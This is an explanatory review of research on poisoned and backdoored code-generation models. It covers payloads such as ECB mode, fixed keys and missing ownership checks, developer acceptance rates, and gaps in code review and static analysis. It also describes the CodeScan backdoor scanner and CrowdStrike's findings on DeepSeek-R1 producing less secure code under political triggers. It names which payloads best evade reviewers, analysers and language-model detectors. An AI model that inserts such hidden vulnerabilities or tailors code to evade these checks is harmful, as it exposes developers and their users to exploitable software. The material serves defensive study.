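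In the study, path traversal in Java came closest to an omitted check. In one example, the insecure code replaces the safe code's call to `securityCheck(filename)` with `filename.trim()`, which only removes surrounding spaces. The models reproduced the flaw in 7 to 10 of 10 answers. But Code Llama also produced it in 5 of 10 answers with safe examples, so the attack accounts for only part of that model's rate.

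Another language model served as the main judge of all these answers. It found the intended weakness in 68 of Qwen's 85 answers across both languages, while a smaller judge model found it in all 85.

*Large Language Models for Code* (2023) covers more kinds of memory error. The researchers trained a small add-on that pushes a model towards insecure code, including C and C++ code with out-of-bounds reads and writes, use after free and integer overflow. The add-on has no trigger and affects every suggestion, so it isn't a backdoor either.

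Ordinary models make these mistakes too. *LLM-CSEC* (2025) reports on 20 sets of C and C++ files written by language models. Between 5% and 35% of the files in each set were vulnerable, and all but one set contained out-of-bounds writes.

### Do these payloads depend too much on the surrounding program?

A model can learn to suggest ECB by learning which letters to put after `AES.MODE_`, but an ownership check has no standard form. One program compares `owner_id`, another compares a company number, and another looks the user up in a list of people with access. A model trained to omit the check therefore has no fixed text to reproduce, and must recognise where a program needs the check. The attacker also has to find out which page lacks the check in a program they may never have seen.

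*Large Language Models for Code* shows one difficulty in teaching a model to omit a check. The researchers collected 803 pairs of functions from before and after a security fix, and used the parts that differed to teach the add-on about security. If a fix only added text, the insecure version had no changed characters to learn from, so the researchers used whole changed lines for insecure versions.

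The functions with memory errors were also long, averaging 112 to 199 lines, compared with 18 for SQL injection. The researchers excluded fixes that made sense in only one project. For example, the repair for an out-of-bounds read in tcpdump, a network monitoring tool, used a check that exists only in tcpdump. These findings show that many of the weaknesses depend on more code than a wrong encryption mode does, though they don't prove that the weaknesses are harder to plant.

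*Poison with Style* tests this more directly by also trying the poisoned models on 1,000 random public scripts. The figures are for prompts that contain the trigger.

| Class | Relevant real scripts | Random real scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Improper input validation (20) | 90.9% | 46.8% |
| Path traversal (22) | 64.8% | 29.8% |
| Command injection (78) | 80.9% | 30.8% |
| Cross-site scripting (79) | 95.2% | 83.2% |
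| SQL injection (89) | 35.3% | 1.0% |

Every class became less common when the script had no particular connection to the weakness. Improper input validation (CWE-20) fell by about half, a smaller relative drop than for path traversal, command injection or SQL injection. It was also the easiest to learn in a preliminary experiment that fine-tuned a model on vulnerable code from public repositories. Its rate rose from 3.4% to 38.2%. After the same kind of training, the rates were 14.2% for path traversal and 2.3% for cross-site scripting.

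These results are evidence against the idea that validation payloads depend especially on context. They are weaker evidence about missing authorization, because a faulty URL test is a short, repeatable pattern. The study also did not score whether the insecure code suited the random scripts, and a URL check would look odd in a program that handles no URLs.

Attacks that don't alter the model's training face a similar problem. In *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion*, Jenko, Mündler and colleagues (2024) added a short comment to the model's input and raised the share of insecure completions by about 50 percentage points, across 16 weaknesses in five languages. They note that an attacker benefits from knowing which weakness is likely to occur in the victim's code. Gadey and colleagues tried 50 requests that their insecure examples were not designed for. The models retrieved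 one of those examples in eight cases and wrote vulnerable code in six of them.

Some classes of payload are harder than others to exploit in an unfamiliar program. Anyone with an account can look for a missing ownership check by changing a number in a URL, without seeing the source code. Exploiting an off-by-one write usually requires a copy of the program and knowledge of its memory layout, and protections in modern operating systems often turn the attempt into a crash. If the target is open source, the attacker can read the code to see whether the developers accepted the suggestion.

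None of these experiments tested whether a backdoored model can learn to omit ownership checks in programs it has not seen. Such a test would need programs whose access rules are written down.

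## Do developers and reviewers notice insecure suggestions?

A payload usually reaches a finished program only if a developer keeps the suggestion and, in many teams, a colleague approves the whole change after reading it. The developer sees a few lines while trying to solve a problem, whereas the reviewer sees a larger change that already works, so results for one decision don't apply to the other.

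### How often developers keep a poisoned suggestion

Oh and colleagues watched 30 professional developers from three companies write three short Python programs. One program encrypted social security numbers with AES, one fetched student records from a database, and one looked up a domain with `nslookup`. The developers averaged ten years of programming experience, and 12 worked in cybersecurity. Nobody told them that the AI tools were poisoned.

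The researchers formed three groups of ten, each including four security specialists. The first group had a completion tool, which proposes the next piece of code as the developer types. The second had a generation tool, which writes a whole snippet from a request in English. Both tools used the same poisoned CodeGen model. The third group had no AI tool.

| Weakness | Generation tool: insecure code | Generation tool: kept the payload | Completion tool: insecure code | Completion tool: kept the payload | No tool: insecure code |
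|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed key | 100% | 90% | 80% | 40% | 44.4% |
| ECB mode | 80% | 80% | 30% | 30% | 11.1% |
| SQL injection | 90% | 90% | 80% | 30% | 90% |
| Shell command injection | 70% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 20% |

The columns headed "kept the payload" give the acceptance rate. The two encryption figures for the group without a tool are out of nine, because one developer did not finish that task.

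Developers using the generation tool accepted ECB and SQL injection at similar rates, but only the ECB rate was much higher than among developers without a tool (last column). Eight of ten developers with the generation tool chose ECB, against one of nine without a tool. For SQL injection, nine out of ten developers in both groups wrote an exploitable query, so an attacker who planted the SQL payload would have gained little.

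The fixed key is harder to judge from these figures because four of the nine developers without a tool also wrote one. Those four made up their own keys, whereas nine developers in the generation group kept a key that the model supplied, which an attacker could know in advance.

The study had no group with an unpoisoned tool, so the differences combine the effect of the poisoning with the effect of having an assistant at all. A clean CodeGen model might also have suggested ECB to some developers.

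In groups this small, one person changes a result by ten percentage points or more. If the tool made no difference, there would be about a 0.5% chance of seeing a gap in ECB use at least as large as the one between the generation group and the group without a tool, according to Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. For the shell command, the probability is about 7%, so that difference is much less certain.

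### What the developers checked

Most developers in the generation group typed a short request, skimmed the answer, ran the code and submitted it if the output was right. Four of the ten said they were not confident that they understood the code.

The completion group used the same model but kept far fewer of its suggestions, mainly because most participants started with a web search. The tool offered nothing when they pasted in a complete example. Those who retyped an example already knew what they wanted to write and often ignored the suggestions.

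One developer in that group first chose CBC, then got an error unrelated to the mode. While he was debugging it, the tool suggested ECB and he accepted. He also accepted the tool's fixed key after an error about key length, trusting the tool to supply one of the right size. A developer trying to clear an error may be especially likely to accept a payload.

Developers without a tool often wrote secure code without thinking about security. Four of them found the same web page, whose example used a random key and EAX, an encryption mode that detects tampering, as GCM does. Eight wrote a safe domain lookup because they called `subprocess.check_output()` with its default settings. One developer said they had avoided SQL injection unintentionally while fixing errors. Good examples and safe defaults protected these programs, but a developer using a poisoned tool gets the tool's suggestions instead.

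Three people in the generation group rejected or repaired some suggestions:

- One replaced ECB with CCM, another mode that detects tampering, but kept the fixed key. She wrote the domain lookup herself, because using the tool earlier had stopped her from considering other solutions.
- Another used a prepared statement for the SQL query and filtered special characters out of the domain. He or she also tried to make a random key by hashing the current time, ran into errors, and went back to the tool's key. (A key made from the time would have been guessable too.)
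- The third wrote his own code for two tasks because he doubted that the tool was reliable. His concern was whether the code would work.

Security specialists did no better overall. Of those given the completion tool, three of the four specialists used ECB, while all six non-specialists chose another mode. With the generation tool, two of four specialists avoided the shell flaw, compared with one of six non-specialists. These groups are far too small to conclude that expertise makes people careless. In interviews, most specialists knew about the general risks, but many were unfamiliar with secure encryption practice and had focused on finishing in time.

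The developers' confidence was also a poor guide to whether their code was secure. They felt surest of their code in the SQL task, which was familiar from their jobs, but 26 of the 30 wrote an exploitable query.

### How far the laboratory results reach

The study counted CBC and CTR as secure modes, although neither detects tampering by itself. If those modes count as weak too, seven of ten developers in the completion group chose a weak mode, compared with eight of ten in the generation group and three of nine without a tool. The completion tool's apparent advantage for encryption therefore depends on counting CBC and CTR as secure.

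The tasks were also artificial, since none of the code was going into a product. More participants worked mainly in C or C++ than in Python. The study ended when participants handed in their programs, so the results don't show how many flaws a colleague or an analyser would have caught later.

The stronger models in current assistants produce working code more often than CodeGen does. Because the developers in the study judged code mainly by whether it worked, they might check a stronger model's suggestions even less, but the study can't confirm that.

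Studies differ on whether unpoisoned assistants make code less secure. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) describes an experiment with 47 students and professionals in which access to an OpenAI model led to less secure code. Oh and colleagues cite a study by Sandoval and colleagues in which students with an AI tool did not introduce more serious security bugs.

#### Knowing what to look for

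Before the laboratory study, Oh and colleagues surveyed 238 people, about 90% of whom were students. The researchers showed respondents two pieces of code, each with a security flaw, and asked them to point out the vulnerable lines.

| Flaw | Respondents who found it |
|---|---|
| Key management | 98 (41.2%) |
| AES encryption | 44 (18.5%) |
| Both | 20 (8.4%) |

These respondents knew they were looking for a vulnerability, so inattention explains less of the result than it does in the laboratory. Most apparently did not know what insecure AES code looks like. Four in five reported some experience in computer security, but that experience correlated only weakly with their scores.

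About 51% of respondents said they trusted completion tools often or always, and only 12% said the same of generation tools. Yet the developers in the laboratory study kept far more of the generation tool's code than of the completion tool's. People who distrust a tool may still accept its code when the program runs. Only three respondents mentioned security as a reason for distrust, and 91.9% of those who answered a follow-up email had never heard of poisoning attacks.

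### What a second person finds

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change before it is added to the main program. On GitHub, the proposal is called a pull request. The reviewer can ask for corrections, approve the change or reject it.

*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) tested whether reviewers notice two kinds of flaw. The study recruited 146 people, most of them working developers, to review about 140 lines of Java from a program that manages employees' holidays. In one version, the code built an SQL query by joining strings. In the other, it accepted a number from the user without checking that it was within limits, so the user could benefit by entering a negative value.

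Each participant saw one version, chosen at random, and the instructions didn't mention security. After the review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, but not which kind. Those who had missed it could look again.

| Result | SQL injection | Missing check on a number |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the first review | 52 of 80 (65%) | 14 of 66 (21%) |
| Found only after the warning | 13 | 7 |
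| Never found | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

The share of reviewers who found the flaw was about three times as high for SQL injection. The paper describes SQL injection as seven times more likely to be found, but that figure is an odds ratio.

Participants who spotted the SQL flaw often said it was common and easy to recognise. The missing check has no such familiar pattern, and the warning was much less help in finding it. Eight people who missed it said they had mistaken an ordinary bug for the vulnerability. The researchers had planted that bug to see whether participants were making an effort, and about half found it.

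Two thirds of these reviewers recognised SQL injection, while nearly all the developers in Oh and colleagues' study wrote code vulnerable to it. The people, languages and tasks were different, so the percentages can't be combined into a single rate for writing and review. Still, the results suggest that someone who forgets about injection while writing a query may recognise it in another person's code. If so, review protects against SQL injection better than one would expect from the high acceptance rate, at least when the query is visible in the change.

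### Security prompts and checklists

A later experiment tested whether reviewers find more flaws when asked to think about security. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 people a 160-line Java change that let users register for a website. The change had two flaws: it hashed passwords with MD5, and if a database error occurred, it wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file.

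One group received no special instructions. The other three were told to look for security problems, and two of these also received a checklist. One got a general list of 22 questions adapted from OWASP's review guide, and the other got a tailored list of seven questions, all relevant to this change. Both lists included items that pointed to the two flaws.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found MD5 | Found the password in the log |
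|---|---|---|---|
| None about security | 33 | 7 (21%) | 1 (3%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 25 (61%) | 19 (46%) |
| The same, with the general checklist | 35 | 20 (57%) | 16 (46%) |
| The same, with the tailored checklist | 41 | 28 (68%) | 19 (46%) |

A simple request roughly tripled the share of reviewers who found MD5. The request had an even larger effect on the log file, which only one reviewer noticed without it. The paper's headline figure, an eightfold increase, is again an odds ratio.

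Neither checklist did statistically significantly better than the request alone. With about 40 people in a group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, such as the rise from 61% to 68% in reviewers who noticed MD5. Even with a checklist written for this exact change, about a third of reviewers missed the weak hash and more than half missed the log entry.

The reviewers' explanations show why the request helped and why the checklists added little. Without the request, reviewers looked at structure and readability, or assumed a separate security assessment would follow. A checklist can direct attention to the hash function, but the reviewer still has to know that MD5 is unsuitable. One participant with a checklist considered MD5 and judged it a good choice. A checklist item that names the unacceptable algorithms might be more useful, though the experiment did not test that.

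Each participant reviewed only one change. If a team attaches the same reminder to every pull request, people may stop reading it, so the size of the effect in daily work is uncertain.

### What reviewers missed in Chromium OS

Records from a real project can show which flaws people miss even when they know the code. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) examined code reviews from Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system. The researchers found 516 reviews in which someone caught a security defect and 374 in which reviewers approved a change that contained one. They identified the missed defects by tracing later security fixes back to the changes that had introduced the problems.

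| Type of defect, with CWE number | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a dangerous function (676) | 53 | 0 |
| Improper synchronisation (662) | 109 | 13 |
| Incorrect calculation (682) | 65 | 17 |
| Memory access outside a buffer (119) | 42 | 16 |
| Improper input validation (20) | 9 | 72 |
| Improper access control (284) | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after its release (672) | 3 | 62 |
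| Insufficient check that data is authentic (345) | 0 | 13 |

These counts don't give the project's detection rate. The researchers collected caught and missed defects in different ways, so the proportions depend partly on how they searched. The counts also leave out defects that nobody found.

Reviewers did well with problems visible in a few lines, such as a call to `strcpy`, but badly with problems that required understanding more of the program, such as errors in access control or in the lifetime of an object in memory. This agrees with the experiment on the missing number check, so a payload that omits an ownership check would have a better chance of approval than one containing a name that reviewers recognise as unsafe.

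The perfect score for dangerous functions may partly result from how the flaws were labelled. A reviewer who sees `strcpy` objects to the function, but if reviewers miss the call and it causes an overflow, whoever reports the bug later may describe it as a memory error. Some missed calls could therefore be counted under memory access.

Reviewers were also more likely to miss a defect when a change touched more directories. This was the strongest of nine factors that distinguished reviews that missed defects from those that caught them. Reviewers were more likely to catch defects in bug fixes, perhaps because they expected trouble in that code. Surprisingly, people who had done more reviews missed more defects. The study doesn't establish why, but experienced reviewers may receive harder changes.

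### Reviewing changes written by agents

With a coding agent, approval may be the first decision a person makes about the code. The agent can choose ECB, run the tests and open a pull request without a developer accepting any line. Oh and colleagues' acceptance rates don't apply here, because nobody rejects or edits the suggestion before the reviewer sees it.

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written changes. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about pull requests written by people and by AI. About 65% said they began with less trust in the AI's work, and 61% said they required more evidence. The share who would block approval while doubts remained was 19.4% for human changes and 43.9% for AI changes. For AI changes, more respondents also relied on working through critical cases themselves, and fewer accepted test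 coverage as sufficient evidence.

These answers are self-reported, and repository records suggest that many changes made by AI agents never receive this attention. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, compared AI and human pull requests in the same GitHub repositories. Most of the AI pull requests had no review, and AI agents dominated the reviews that took place. When people took part, they often gave the agent instructions without assessing the code independently.

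*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a similar finding, that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no record of human review. According to *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), He and colleagues found that automated review had already overtaken human review in repositories that adopt coding agents.

Someone may have read the code even if there is no record of a review. The owner of a small project, for example, may check an agent's work and merge it without commenting. Public GitHub projects may also follow looser rules than companies do. Even so, a survey of careful reviewers can't show how carefully people treat changes that get no formal review.

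*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that, across 278,790 code review conversations, human reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. The extra rounds may reflect closer scrutiny or just more mistakes to correct, and they don't show whether reviewers found security flaws.

#### Security work and ordinary work

In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined more than 33,000 pull requests by five coding agents and identified 1,293, or about 4%, as security-related. Maintainers merged these less often than the agents' other pull requests and took longer to review them. The researchers interpret this as closer human scrutiny.

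That caution may not extend to a payload. The researchers searched titles and descriptions for security terms and checked the results by hand, so their sample consists of changes that openly concern security. A poisoned suggestion could just as easily be in a change called "Add invoice export", which gives the reviewer no cue to think about security. Braz and colleagues' control groups, who also had no cue, found few of the less familiar flaws.

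Maintainers also merge many agent changes without revision. Siddiq and colleagues cite a study by Watanabe and colleagues of Claude Code in 157 open-source projects. Maintainers accepted 83.8% of Claude Code's pull requests, compared with 91.0% of those written by people. The shares merged without revision were 54.9% and 58.5%. A merge shows that the maintainers were satisfied with the code, but it isn't evidence that the code was secure.

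#### Labels and large changes

Telling reviewers that AI wrote the code has had mixed effects. Rahman and colleagues describe a laboratory study by Tang and colleagues in which 28 students inspected and repaired code from a language model. Students who knew where the code came from put more effort into some kinds of checking and performed better. But in a larger experiment by Singh and colleagues, 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision labelled as human or AI work, and the label had no statistically supported effect. A label may have less effect than asking reviewers to look for security problems, as Braz and colleagues did, because it gives reviewers nothing specific to look for.

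In Singh and colleagues' experiment, developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Together with the Chromium OS result on directories, this is a reason to worry about agents that change many files at once. Glas, Nirschl and colleagues (2026), in *Insecure by design?*, add that the volume and speed of AI-written code can overwhelm manual review. They also cite interviews in which developers overestimated their ability to catch flaws in AI output.

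Reviewers sometimes reject code because it is too complicated. In Siddiq and colleagues' sample, complexity and long-winded text were more strongly associated with rejection than security topics were. Large changes could therefore be more likely to fail review, but also more likely to contain an unnoticed flaw if they pass.

A team can ask an agent to split its work into small pull requests and have a person review each one specifically for security. But small pull requests don't help if the reviewer needs context from another one. If one pull request adds a function that loads an invoice and another makes that function available on the web, a reviewer has to see both to notice that neither checks whether the user owns the invoice.

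## What do automated checks find, and can they show intent?

Automated checks can cover every change to a program, including the many agent-written ones that no person reviews. They find most cases of weak encryption settings and disabled certificate validation that appear in their usual form, but few cases of missing ownership checks. They also can't show whether a weakness was planted or was an ordinary mistake.

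### Pattern rules and data-flow rules

A static analyser first turns the program into a syntax tree, which records, for example, which function each line calls and with which arguments. A pattern rule describes part of such a tree. Bandit, a free analyser for Python, has a rule that matches `requests` calls with the argument `verify=False`, however the line is spaced.

Pattern rules are quick and need only one file, but they rarely use information from the rest of the program. For example, Bandit reports `hashlib.md5(data)` even if the program uses the hash only to name cached files.

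Data-flow rules use more of the program. The rule's author lists the sources, sinks and sanitisers for a weakness, and the analyser works out which values an outsider could have influenced:

| Line | What the analyser concludes |
|---|---|
| `name = request.args["name"]` | `name` is untrusted, because the line is a source |
| `label = name.strip()` | `label` is untrusted too, because trimming spaces is not a sanitiser |
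| `cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + label + "'")` | Untrusted text has reached a sink, so the analyser reports it |
| `cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = %s", (label,))` | Nothing to report, because the value is a parameter |

When the analyser can't see a function's code, it has to assume either that the result is trustworthy, and may miss a real flaw, or that it isn't, and will raise false alarms. A company that has written its own sanitiser may get such alarms until someone adds the sanitiser to the rule.

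### Which payloads have a rule?

The table below lists checks that Bandit, CodeQL and Semgrep document for the plain form of each payload. Numbers starting with B are Bandit's rule numbers.

| Payload | Check that finds its plain form | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|
| ECB mode | CodeQL, "Use of a broken or weak cryptographic algorithm" | Pattern |
| MD5 | B324 | Pattern |
| Low iteration count | A rule with a minimum that the team sets | Pattern |
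| Fixed key | Secret scanners, for some kinds of key | Pattern |
| Tokens from `random` | B311 | Pattern |
| Certificate validation off | B501; CodeQL, "Request without certificate validation" | Pattern |
| Binding to all interfaces | B104 | Pattern |
| SQL injection, command injection, path traversal | CodeQL's injection rules | Data flow |
| Direct call to Jinja2 | Semgrep, `direct-use-of-jinja2` | Pattern |
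| Unsafe deserialization | B301 for pickle, B506 for YAML | Pattern |
| Faulty URL check | CodeQL, "Incomplete URL substring sanitization" | Pattern |
| Unbounded copy, use after free | CodeQL's rules for C and C++ | Mixed |
| Off-by-one error | No dependable rule if the array's size is set elsewhere | – |
| Package that the attacker controls | No dependable rule | – |
| Missing ownership check | No dependable rule | – |

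Some of these rules catch less than they appear to. B104 searches for the text `0.0.0.0`, whereas CodeQL's equivalent also covers the empty string. A rule for iteration counts flags only values below its minimum, so one that still uses 1,000 would accept 2,023. Secret scanners recognise keys with a known format, such as those that cloud companies issue, but a key made of 16 arbitrary bytes has no such format.

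For a malicious package, the analyser sees an ordinary import line, so the protection has to come from controls on what developers can install.

A general-purpose analyser can't find a missing ownership check because it has no record of which users may see which data. A team can write a rule for its own program, such as one that reports every invoice query without `owner_id`. This works only if the program always checks ownership the same way and the rule's author knows the access policy.

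### How much do analysers miss?

Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026), in *Hidden in the Comments*, tested several checks on the same insecure code. They gave each of ten open models 700 unfinished Flask functions, each with a comment that asked for something insecure. The models were not poisoned, but the code they wrote contained many of the same weaknesses, most often SQL injection and cross-site scripting.

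Five detectors scored the answers: Bandit, a data-flow analyser, a set of hand-written patterns, a secret scanner and Phi-3, a small language model. An answer counted as vulnerable if any of them reported a weakness of at least medium severity. The researchers calculated how much of this vulnerable code each detector would have missed on its own.

| Check | Vulnerable answers missed |
|---|---|
| Bandit | 78.6% |
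| Data-flow analyser | 67.9% |
| Phi-3 | 29.0% |
| All three together | 21.6% |

These percentages depend on the detectors being right, because no person checked whether the flagged answers were vulnerable. The hand-written patterns or the secret scanner, the only other detectors, must have flagged the 21.6% that all three checks missed. Some of these may be false alarms. When the researchers left out the hand-written patterns, the share of answers counted as vulnerable fell from 77–92% to about 46–79%, depending on the model.

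The figures could also be too low, because they omit any weakness that all five detectors missed. Either way, Bandit's result shows that a team can conclude little from a clean report. Bandit relies on pattern rules, but several of the ten weaknesses in the test, such as open redirects, depend on where a value came from.

In the same study, the five detectors together flagged 1.7% to 5.1% of answers to 700 ordinary Python tasks, depending on the model. Even if every report was wrong, false alarms affected at most about one answer in twenty. The rate could be higher in web applications, because most of these tasks had little to do with security.

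CodeQL probably does better than Bandit on some poisoned code. *Poison with Style* used CodeQL to score its attack, so a team that ran the same rules on its own code would have had a good chance of finding the payloads. The paper's claim that the attack withstands static analysis of the finished code can therefore hold only for other analysers.

### Language models as code reviewers

Researchers have also altered payloads so that static analysers and GPT-4 missed them. Yan and colleagues tested whether newer language models could find such code, using 300 samples covering 15 weaknesses. Half had been altered to get past static analysers, and the other half had been altered further to get past GPT-4.

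Each model reviewed the samples in two ways. In an open review, it could report up to three weaknesses of its own choosing. In a named review, the researchers told it which weakness to look for.

| Model | Aimed at analysers, open review | Aimed at analysers, named review | Aimed at GPT-4, open review | Aimed at GPT-4, named review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 36.0% | 67.3% | 12.0% | 22.7% |
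| GPT-5 mini | 94.7% | 100% | 94.7% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.3% | 99.3% | 88.7% | 100% |

Even without a hint, the newer models found most of the insecure code that GPT-4 had missed. A team could therefore rescan old code with a current model and find weaknesses that an earlier scan missed.

Asking about a specific weakness helped most when the code might be legitimate. In open reviews, GPT-5.4 reported binding to all interfaces in only 9 of 20 samples, but it reported it in all 20 when asked about that weakness.

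All 300 samples in the test were vulnerable, though, so a model that answered "yes" every time would have scored 100% in the named reviews. The test therefore didn't measure how often these models raise false alarms. That is a serious gap, because developers will soon ignore a reviewer that flags every second pull request.

The choice of model matters a lot, as the disagreement between Gadey and colleagues' two judge models also suggests. Munir and colleagues' 29% miss rate comes from Phi-3, which is much weaker than GPT-5 mini, so we can infer little from it about what a current model would miss.

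Attackers can use newer models too. Yan and colleagues produced a payload that GPT-5 did not detect. A detector that scores well on code designed to fool GPT-4 may still miss code designed to fool later models.

A language model also needs the access policy to find a missing ownership check. Unlike a static analyser, it can use a policy written in plain English, so a team could include the policy in the request, though none of these tests did.

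### CodeScan: testing the model itself

The checks above examine code only after the model has suggested it. CodeScan, also by Yan and colleagues, looks for the payload before anyone uses the model. A defender can run it by sending prompts and reading the answers, without access to the weights or training data and without knowing the trigger.

CodeScan works because of a side effect of poisoning. Once a poisoned model has written the first token of its payload, it tends to write the rest, even if the trigger is absent. The defender can therefore supply possible first tokens and see what follows:

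1. The defender names a weakness, such as disabled certificate validation, and gathers 20 harmless prompts for it. Each prompt is real code that stops just before the security decision.
2. CodeScan adds the same token to the end of all 20 prompts, and the model completes them.
3. CodeScan compares the completions line by line and looks for a structure that many of them share. It ignores differences in variable names, constants and function arguments at this stage.
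4. If it finds a shared structure, it reconstructs the most common version, including the arguments.
5. A language model, GPT-5 mini in the main tests, judges whether that code contains the named weakness. If so, CodeScan reports the model as poisoned and displays the code. Otherwise, it moves on to the next token.

CodeScan needs the judgement step because harmless code can also be very repetitive. After the word `month`, for example, a model may write the same list from January to December for every prompt. BAIT, an earlier scanner that looks only for repeated text, wrongly flagged 70% of clean models on average. The comparison step mainly saves time. Judging every completion without looking for a shared structure worked almost as well as CodeScan but took about three times as long.

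#### Deciding whether completions agree

At each line, CodeScan sorts the completions into groups with the same structure. It accepts the largest group if it has more than five members and is at least twice the size of the next one. If no group stands out like this, CodeScan calculates the entropy of the group sizes, a measure of how evenly the completions are spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of completions in group i. For K groups, the highest possible entropy is log₂ K, which occurs when all the groups are the same size. CodeScan treats the completions as having no common structure if H is more than 85% of this maximum. The following group sizes are invented examples for 20 completions:

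| Group sizes | Calculation | What CodeScan does |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 5, 3 | The largest group is 2.4 times the next | Follows the largest group to the next line |
| 9, 9, 1, 1 | H is 1.47, or 73% of the maximum | Follows both large groups |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | H is 2, or 100% of the maximum | Stops and keeps only the lines shared so far |

#### What the tests found

The researchers evaluated CodeScan on 117 models, 111 with about seven billion parameters and six with between 14 and 34 billion. They had poisoned 84 of the smaller models with four published attacks and left the other 27 clean. The main tests covered cross-site scripting through Jinja2, disabled certificate validation, and binding to all interfaces.

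CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned models and recovered the actual payload from 81 of them. From the other three models, it recovered different code. It also worked on a model that carried all three payloads at once. In a separate test with varying amounts of poisoned data, it recovered the payload even from models that rarely produced it.

CodeScan wrongly flagged two of the 27 clean models, a false positive rate of 7.41%. With so few clean models, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 24%. The mistakes came from the language model that judged the code. For example, it treated a meaningless expression as the name of a real setting.

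Even a 7.41% false positive rate is high if poisoned models are rare. If one model in 1,000 were poisoned, scanning all 1,000 for the right weakness would flag that model and about 74 clean ones. Scanning for 15 weaknesses would wrongly flag about two thirds of clean models, assuming the same error rate for each weakness and independent errors. A person would have to examine the recovered code for each flag, though this is quick because the code is short.

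A CodeScan scan took about 58 minutes on average. The main limitation is that the defender has to name the weaknesses in advance, so CodeScan can't find a payload in a class that nobody thought to test. Yan and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that known attacks target well-established weaknesses, and they also had success with path traversal and deserialization. But an attacker who knows which weaknesses a company scans for could choose another.

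CodeScan also looks for code that recurs, so it would probably not work for missing ownership checks. The researchers did not test that class.

#### A flagged model may be clean

A more basic difficulty is that clean models also write insecure code. In the tests on binding to all interfaces, they often wrote code that binds to an empty address, which has the same effect as `0.0.0.0`, because tutorials commonly do this. The researchers told the judge to ignore that version, since it was not the one they had planted. Without this instruction, CodeScan would have flagged more clean models.

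The researchers could make the exception because they knew what they had planted. A defender with an unfamiliar model lacks that knowledge and would see only that the model keeps suggesting the same insecure line, which a popular tutorial can cause as easily as an attacker can.

### How much insecure code do ordinary models write?

To recognise unusual behaviour, a defender needs to know the normal rate of insecure code, but published rates vary widely. The widely cited figure of about 40% for GitHub Copilot's suggestions comes from a 2022 study by Pearce and colleagues and concerns a much older model. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) gives a more recent figure of 19% for DeepSeek-R1.

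| Study | What the models had to write | Insecure answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues, 2022 | Code where security mattered | About 40% |
| CrowdStrike, 2025 | 50 tasks in ten areas of security | 19% |
| *Broken by Default*, 2026 | Code from seven ordinary models | 55.8% |
| Munir and colleagues, 2026 | 700 ordinary Python tasks | 1.7% to 5.1% |

The choice of tasks probably explains much of this range. A model has far fewer opportunities to write a vulnerability in a function that sorts a list than in a login page. The studies also define "insecure" differently. Munir and colleagues counted reports from five detectors, while CrowdStrike had a language model score each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

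The studies also tested different models. CrowdStrike found that newer models generally wrote more secure code than older ones, and that reasoning models wrote more secure code than other models of the same size. Munir and colleagues tested models with at most 13 billion parameters, so the low rate they found reflects easy tasks more than the models' ability to write secure code.

A high rate alone is therefore not evidence of poisoning. It is more useful to compare the same model's answers with and without the suspected trigger, as CrowdStrike did for DeepSeek-R1.

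### The DeepSeek-R1 report

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released the R1 model with public weights in January 2025. In November 2025, CrowdStrike, a US security company, reported that R1 wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. R1 is in use outside the laboratory, unlike the models that researchers poisoned for their experiments.

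#### What CrowdStrike measured

CrowdStrike ran the full R1 model, with 671 billion parameters, outside DeepSeek's app, so the app's filters could not affect the results. It wrote 50 coding tasks and combined them with 121 versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before the user's request. Some versions named a type of customer, such as a financial institution, and some added a political reference, such as "based in Taiwan" or "run by Uyghurs". These details were irrelevant to the tasks. R1 answered each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts.

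Without the additions, 19% of R1's answers were vulnerable. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. CrowdStrike also reports that references to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, and the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, led to significantly less secure code.

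A language model judged the answers. When checked against a human reviewer on 85 of them, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. Random mistakes by the judge would tend to hide a difference between prompts, so they probably did not cause the gap.

Chance is harder to rule out for the Tibet figure. Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable answers. If the 19% also comes from 250 answers, it is about 48. In a single comparison, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. But if 120 versions are compared with the baseline, one or two would probably come out this much worse by chance.

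The industrial setting may also explain part of the increase. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* gives earlier CrowdStrike figures that the Washington Post had published. When the prompt asked for code for an industrial control system and made no political reference, 22.8% of R1's answers had flaws. Assuming both sets of figures come from the same test, adding Tibet raised that rate by only 4.4 points, or 11 answers in 250, which could easily be chance.

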